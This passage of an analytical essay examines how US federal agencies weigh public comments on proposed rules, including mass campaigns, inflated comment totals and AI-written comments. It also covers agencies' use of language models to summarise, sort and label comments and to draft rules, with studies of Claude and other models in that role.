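The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* warns that "many in the public" mistakenly believe form letters count as votes. It advises that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters, and EPA gives the same advice. But both agencies also tell readers that public support or opposition "may help guide important public policies", which could easily lead them to think that the number of comments matters.

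Livermore blamed some of the confusion on the agencies, which tell people that their voices matter and then look mainly for technical content. They could make popular participation count, or tell people plainly that a comment without expertise is very unlikely to change anything. Livermore said agencies had been reluctant to say this for obvious reasons. Mendelson would prefer that agencies listen, but accepts that an honest warning would be better than the current ambiguity.

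### Evidence on what moves agencies

Balla, who has studied mass comment campaigns with colleagues, said on the Regulatory Transparency Project podcast that these campaigns are less connected than substantive comments to the changes agencies make between proposed and final rules. The best example Balla could give of the number of comments alone changing a rule was the organic food standard, by then more than 20 years old. By contrast, Michael Halpern of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2014) that there is evidence that mass comments influence their targets.

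Campaigns may also work through politicians. Devin Judge-Lord, a political scientist whose research Dooling and Febrizio mention, examined in *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* whether public pressure helps lobbying coalitions get the rules they want. The chapter uses text analysis to identify the coalitions and hand-coding to determine whether each one succeeded in a random sample of rules. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, Judge-Lord reports that members of Congress tend to be more involved when campaigns are larger, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side are more likely to win. A controversial rule might attract both campaigners and politicians, so the correlation does not prove that the campaigns caused the wins. But it suggests how the number of comments could affect a rule even if the agency's staff ignore it. During the podcast, Judge-Lord quoted an official who said that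 mass comments had given the Federal Trade Commission "political cover" for its Do Not Call rule on telemarketing.

The most detailed recent test is *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), an audit of EPA rules from 2010 to 2022. Fan and Yao used a language model to split proposed rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match comments to them. This produced 12,243 obligations from 29 rulemakings. EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Part of the overall gap therefore seems to exist because some rulemakings both attracted more comments and changed more.

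Support and opposition made no clear difference. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that EPA does not simply add up preferences, which fits Dooling and Febrizio's account. But the test is fairly weak, because some obligations appear in both groups, one opponent is not a mass campaign, and the figures show whether EPA changed an obligation, not whether it made the change commenters wanted. Most revisions were to obligations that no comment had addressed, so substantive comments may not be causing much of the change either.

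Other studies suggest that good information has limited influence. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, and more often when people asked for clearer wording than when they asked for a different policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations. But it also cites Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies often discuss a comment to defend the rule in court.

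Some commenters also write with the courts in mind. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) found that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send very long comments that seem designed to fill the record with material for a later lawsuit. A 900-page submission may contain a lot of technical information and still not be meant to help the agency write a better rule.

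### How far to trust the totals

Even if comments were treated as votes, they would be hard to count. For the 2026 grants proposal with the inflated total, Regulations.gov showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. According to Marcum and Haddad, until GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026, commenters could enter any number up to 999,999 for how many people their comment represented. A single person could therefore have produced the entire gap of 331,952.

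Six days after removing the question, GSA changed the label on the total to explain that it includes unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules from the 20 months before the change, and in most of them the number of comments received was close to the number posted. Inflated totals were therefore probably uncommon, but a few were extreme. For example, a Copyright Office rule on paying royalties showed 91,510 comments received and none posted.

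A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have an innocent explanation. EPA often posts one copy of a form letter to stand for thousands. For its 2025 proposal on which waters federal law protects, EPA received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, and 47 of the posted documents represented mass campaigns. Counting only posted comments would badly understate how many people wrote to EPA.

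Most rules never attract enough comments for any of this to matter. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million posted comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets, or about 317 per docket, but that average is misleading because a few dockets hold a very large share. Balla put the usual number at a few dozen, and no more than a couple of hundred. But large dockets are becoming more common. Agencies posted an average of about 279,000 comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine found that the increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets.

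## How agencies should weigh comments that AI may have written, and who should do it

An agency that treats comments as information can weigh each one by checking its content, regardless of who or what wrote it. Dooling and Febrizio therefore saw little use for AI detectors and thought agencies should rely mainly on their staff to catch false claims. They also thought AI could help staff get through the comments, but worried about how much of that work an agency should hand over to AI.

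### What staff could do with an AI detector

In their Brookings essay, Dooling and Febrizio expected that agencies would be tempted to spend money on software that estimates whether AI wrote a comment. They noted that such software was not fully reliable, but their main objection would apply even to a perfect detector. They read the APA as allowing people to submit text that ChatGPT drafted, and staff who knew that AI had written a comment would still have to judge whether it was true and how much weight it deserved.

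Suppose a father whose child was burned by a firework gives ChatGPT the facts, and it turns them into a clear letter. A consultant writes another letter without AI but cites a safety study that does not exist. Even a perfect AI detector would flag only the father's letter, so staff who discounted flagged comments would give his facts less weight than the consultant's nonexistent study.

Dooling and Febrizio considered whether flagging a comment as possibly AI-written might prompt staff to read it more sceptically, but doubted that this would be "reasoned or fair". An agency has to justify its rule in court, and it could not justify ignoring accurate injury data on the grounds that software wrote the letter. The extra scepticism would be most likely to hurt people who need help with writing, whom Dooling and Febrizio hoped AI would bring into the process.

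A detector might still help agencies find malattributed comments. If thousands of flagged comments arrived within an hour, staff could ask some of the people named on them whether they had sent anything, though the burst of submissions would probably be a better clue than the flag.

### Checking the facts, and the time it takes

Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission could check a suspicious injury study by looking for the publication, asking the commenter for the raw data and comparing the totals with the Commission's own records. Other commenters may help, because the docket is public and a manufacturer has good reason to expose an invented study that could get its product banned. But nobody outside the agency has much time to respond to a comment that arrives on the last day.

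Dooling and Febrizio accept that rulemaking is slow but see the time spent weighing comments as a protection against deception. They also rely on cooperation among agencies and on court review, though courts can step in only if someone discovers a false study and sues.

These safeguards are meant for false comments and do little about a large number of honest ones, the case that concerned Dooling and Febrizio. If 5,000 people used AI to write accurate accounts of different fireworks accidents, nobody would have broken a rule, so the agency would have nothing to filter out. Checking the accounts at 20 minutes each would take one employee about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks.

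Staff could save time by grouping the accounts by product and checking a sample from each group. That would work well for common defects, but it would probably miss one that only a single commenter noticed, such as a fuse that burns faster in damp weather. Dooling and Febrizio offered no solution beyond suggesting that the White House and Congress might need to oversee the process more closely.

The growth in large dockets that Marcum and Paine found has probably made the problem harder, and some agencies now have fewer people to read the comments. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office.

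### The 2023 workflow and the government's "thinking work"

Dooling and Febrizio suggested that agencies could use AI to manage the volume of comments. A language model would summarise them, sort them into categories that staff had chosen, and group those with similar content or style. Staff would then outline the agency's responses, and the model would rewrite the outline in the style of the Federal Register, the government's official journal for rules and notices.

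An agency could also train an existing model further on its own documents. EPA's air office, for example, could use material about the Clean Air Act and its responses to comments on earlier rules. Dooling and Febrizio thought an agency that did this should publish the extra training material. They expected the tools to be most useful to staff who knew the subject well enough to correct them.

They worried about who does the "thinking work" of government. Dooling had explored a similar problem with Rachel Potter in their research on contractors who draft regulations, which asked whether drafting a rule should count as an "inherently governmental function", meaning work that an agency may not give to a contractor. Contractors can supply expertise and extra capacity, but an agency that relies on them too much risks conflicts of interest. A consulting firm that helps write the fireworks rule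 might also have a fireworks importer as a client.

Dooling and Febrizio left open whether a language model, which has training data but no clients, would be more or less biased than a contractor, or would pose a different kind of problem. They thought a model trained on existing texts could reinforce the status quo in some cases and help people make new connections in others.

Their own workflow leaves staff to decide how to respond, but the model summarizes the comments first. If the summary omits a manufacturer's test results, the official who outlines the responses will not know to address them. Sorting comments is more than clerical work because it involves deciding which ones matter.

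Staff could reduce this risk by reading some of the comments that the model set aside. Suppose it marks 28,000 of 30,000 comments as adding nothing new, and staff read a random 300 of those without finding a significant point. They could then be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the set-aside comments contain one. That could still be as many as 280 comments, so the sample would show that the model was not failing badly but could not rule out missed points.

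### The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation plans to give AI a much larger role in writing rules. According to ProPublica, the department showed more than 100 employees in December 2025 how its version of Google's Gemini could draft them. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and that most of a rule's preamble is "word salad". Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January that "we want good enough", according to notes of the meeting. Zerzan wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

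The presenter's remark about preambles is hard to reconcile with the law. An agency uses the preamble to explain its rule and answer significant comments, so a court will look there for the agency's reasoning. The agency could lose the case if the preamble contains plausible-sounding filler instead.

Dooling told ProPublica that the many words a tool can produce do not necessarily "add up to a high-quality government decision". She thought it made sense to try such tools, but "with a lot of skepticism". In their 2023 essay, she and Febrizio likewise saw a use for AI in agency work but wanted experts to check it. Under the department's plan, Gemini would write the draft and staff would correct it, which reverses the order of Dooling and Febrizio's workflow.

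A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that the models would make decisions rather than just support them. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because employees would still edit the drafts. But an employee with a polished draft and a 30-day deadline may have little opportunity to ask whether the rule is a good idea.

The Department of Transportation (2026) has since posted an AI policy under which a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate AI results before the department uses them in a final action document. The policy is dated 26 August but gives its effective date as "July XX". It also requires the department to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records to another system. Lawsuits over a rule usually come much later, so unless staff had saved the prompts, a judge might see the department's explanation but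 be unable to find out what staff had asked Gemini to write.

### The tools agencies use on comments

EPA has described a more limited role for AI. In a notice on its website, last updated in October 2025, EPA says it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate and sort the arguments in them, and summarize individual comments. Humans supervise the process and draft the responses, which they must base on the comments themselves. This resembles the 2023 workflow, except that EPA does not mention using AI to polish the responses.

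EPA says only that it may use AI to sort comments in "certain rulemakings", so people commenting on a particular rule cannot tell whether AI will sort theirs. Environmental groups objected to this while EPA was preparing to repeal its endangerment finding, the basis for its greenhouse gas rules. They asked for a "detailed disclosure" of any AI use in that rulemaking, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Chemnick's *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (2025) that the need for transparency grows as AI comes closer to making or informing major policy decisions.

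The APA may already require agencies to disclose some uses of AI. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, notes in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies must reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions of any computer model they use. Ascher concedes that this may not cover every use of AI. A program that only sorts comments into folders is quite different from a model that predicts pollution. Ascher suggests that commenters ask the agency directly which product it used, what prompts staff gave it and how they checked the results. The agency would probably owe them a reasoned response.

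Other agencies use AI to label commenters' positions or sentiment. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation was using AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. In its own strategy, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, the department promises a tool that will quickly categorise and synthesise large volumes of comments for staff to review.

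The CDC project began in July 2023, according to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the AI inventory of HHS, the CDC's parent department. CDC staff had already tried sorting comments on a quarantine rule by topic and sentiment. They turned to generative AI because a classifier trained on the arguments about one rule might not work on the next. HHS also recorded there that documentation of the data for training and evaluating the model was missing or unavailable, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the labels are.

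The CDC also has a tool that sorts comments by topic. Staff manually review every comment after using it, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*. Manual review is safer than relying on the labels alone, but it limits how much time the tool can save.

### Why sentiment labels could turn comments back into votes

Imagine three comments on the proposed ban on fireworks that tip over. One person writes only "I oppose this ban". The manufacturer also opposes it, but encloses results from its tests of a wider base. A mother writes that she is furious that the fireworks are still on sale.

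A tool that labels positions would mark the first two comments as opposed to the ban and the mother's as supportive. A sentiment tool, which measures emotional tone, might label her comment negative too, even though she wants the ban. The Commission would not learn about the wider base from either label, and that is the most useful information in the three comments.

Labels that mark comments as for or against a rule are easy to add up, and an official may find it hard to ignore a chart showing 10,000 comments against the rule and 400 in favour. Another 10,000 AI-written objections would change that chart, giving fake opposition influence it would not have if the agency ignored the totals.

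Labels could also help staff find the best arguments on each side, or check that they had not read only the comments they agreed with. The risk would be much lower if the tool linked each label to the commenter's reasons and left the totals out of briefings for senior officials.

Former federal officials also warned in Lee's report that courts might overturn rules because of how agencies used AI, since the APA requires reasoned decisions and people generally cannot work out how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This risk seems most serious when an agency relies on the AI's conclusion as its reason. If staff read the comments and give their own reasons, a judge can assess those reasons without knowing how the sorting software works.

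### Tests of AI in rulemaking

In an experiment for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Raso found signs that AI can be swayed by the number of comments (*AI-Generated Regulation*, 2025). Raso gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, a proposed rule on refunding baggage fees when bags arrive late and all the substantive comments on it, and asked it to draft the final rule. Airlines had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments and consumer groups had sent four. Every change Claude recommended favoured the airlines.

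Raso then repeated the exercise with only four comments that covered most of the issues, two from airline associations and two from consumer advocates. The new draft was closer to the rule the Department of Transportation had adopted.

| Provision | Department's final rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due, domestic flights | After 12 hours | After 18 hours | After 12 hours |
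| Refund due, international flights | After 15 hours, or 30 for flights longer than 12 hours | After 30 hours | After 15 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the passenger can leave the plane | When the passenger reports the bag missing | When the passenger can leave the plane |

This suggests that Claude gave too much weight to the number of comments. But the second draft may have changed because removing 25 comments also removed the details and arguments in them. The test covered only one rule, and the department's decision may not have been the right one. Raso also found that Claude's summaries generally captured the main points, which supports using AI to help people read comments more than it supports using AI to decide what to do about them.

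Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not hold today. A better test would give a current model the same arguments each time and change only the number of comments that contain them.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, ran a much larger test of a different skill in November. They collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The models' comments were broader and more general, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions, and asking them to adopt a persona did not solve the problem.

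A low match is not always a failure, since a model might raise a good point that everyone else missed. The models also wrote comments rather than weighing them, so the results neither confirm nor refute Raso's finding. But an agency that asked AI to predict the objections to a rule, instead of reading the comments, could easily miss points raised by unions and people with direct experience.

The study also gives some idea of how well AI can sort comments. To trace how agencies respond, Spangher and colleagues built software that matches comments to the agency's answers. They tested it on the FCC's net neutrality docket, where the FCC had cited individual comments. It recovered 88% of roughly 1,200 known matches, which is impressive for a docket of about 25 million comments. Some of the misses may reflect vague citations, but an agency using similar software would still need people to look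 for what it missed.

### Official responses

In November 2024, Revesz, then the head of OIRA in the White House, described what the office was doing about mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. OIRA was promoting de-duplication software and working with GSA on extra checks when people submit comments. It had also set up an informal working group in which dozens of regulatory staff from different agencies shared advice. This was the kind of cooperation Dooling and Febrizio had hoped for. But Revesz was only reporting progress and set no rules for agencies, and his statement now survives only in an archive of the Biden White House website.

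Since December 2022, Congress has required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, as Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points out. Outsiders can learn about tools such as the CDC's through these inventories, but the entries describe each tool in general terms and do not show whether staff used it on a particular docket.

ACUS is now studying how agencies receive comments, analyse them and develop responses. Its 2021 recommendation was mostly about managing troublesome comments. According to a summary on the Notice & Comment blog, the new project will also examine how agencies use contractors and AI for this work, two subjects that Dooling connected in 2023. ACUS asked the public for input on 26 October 2026.
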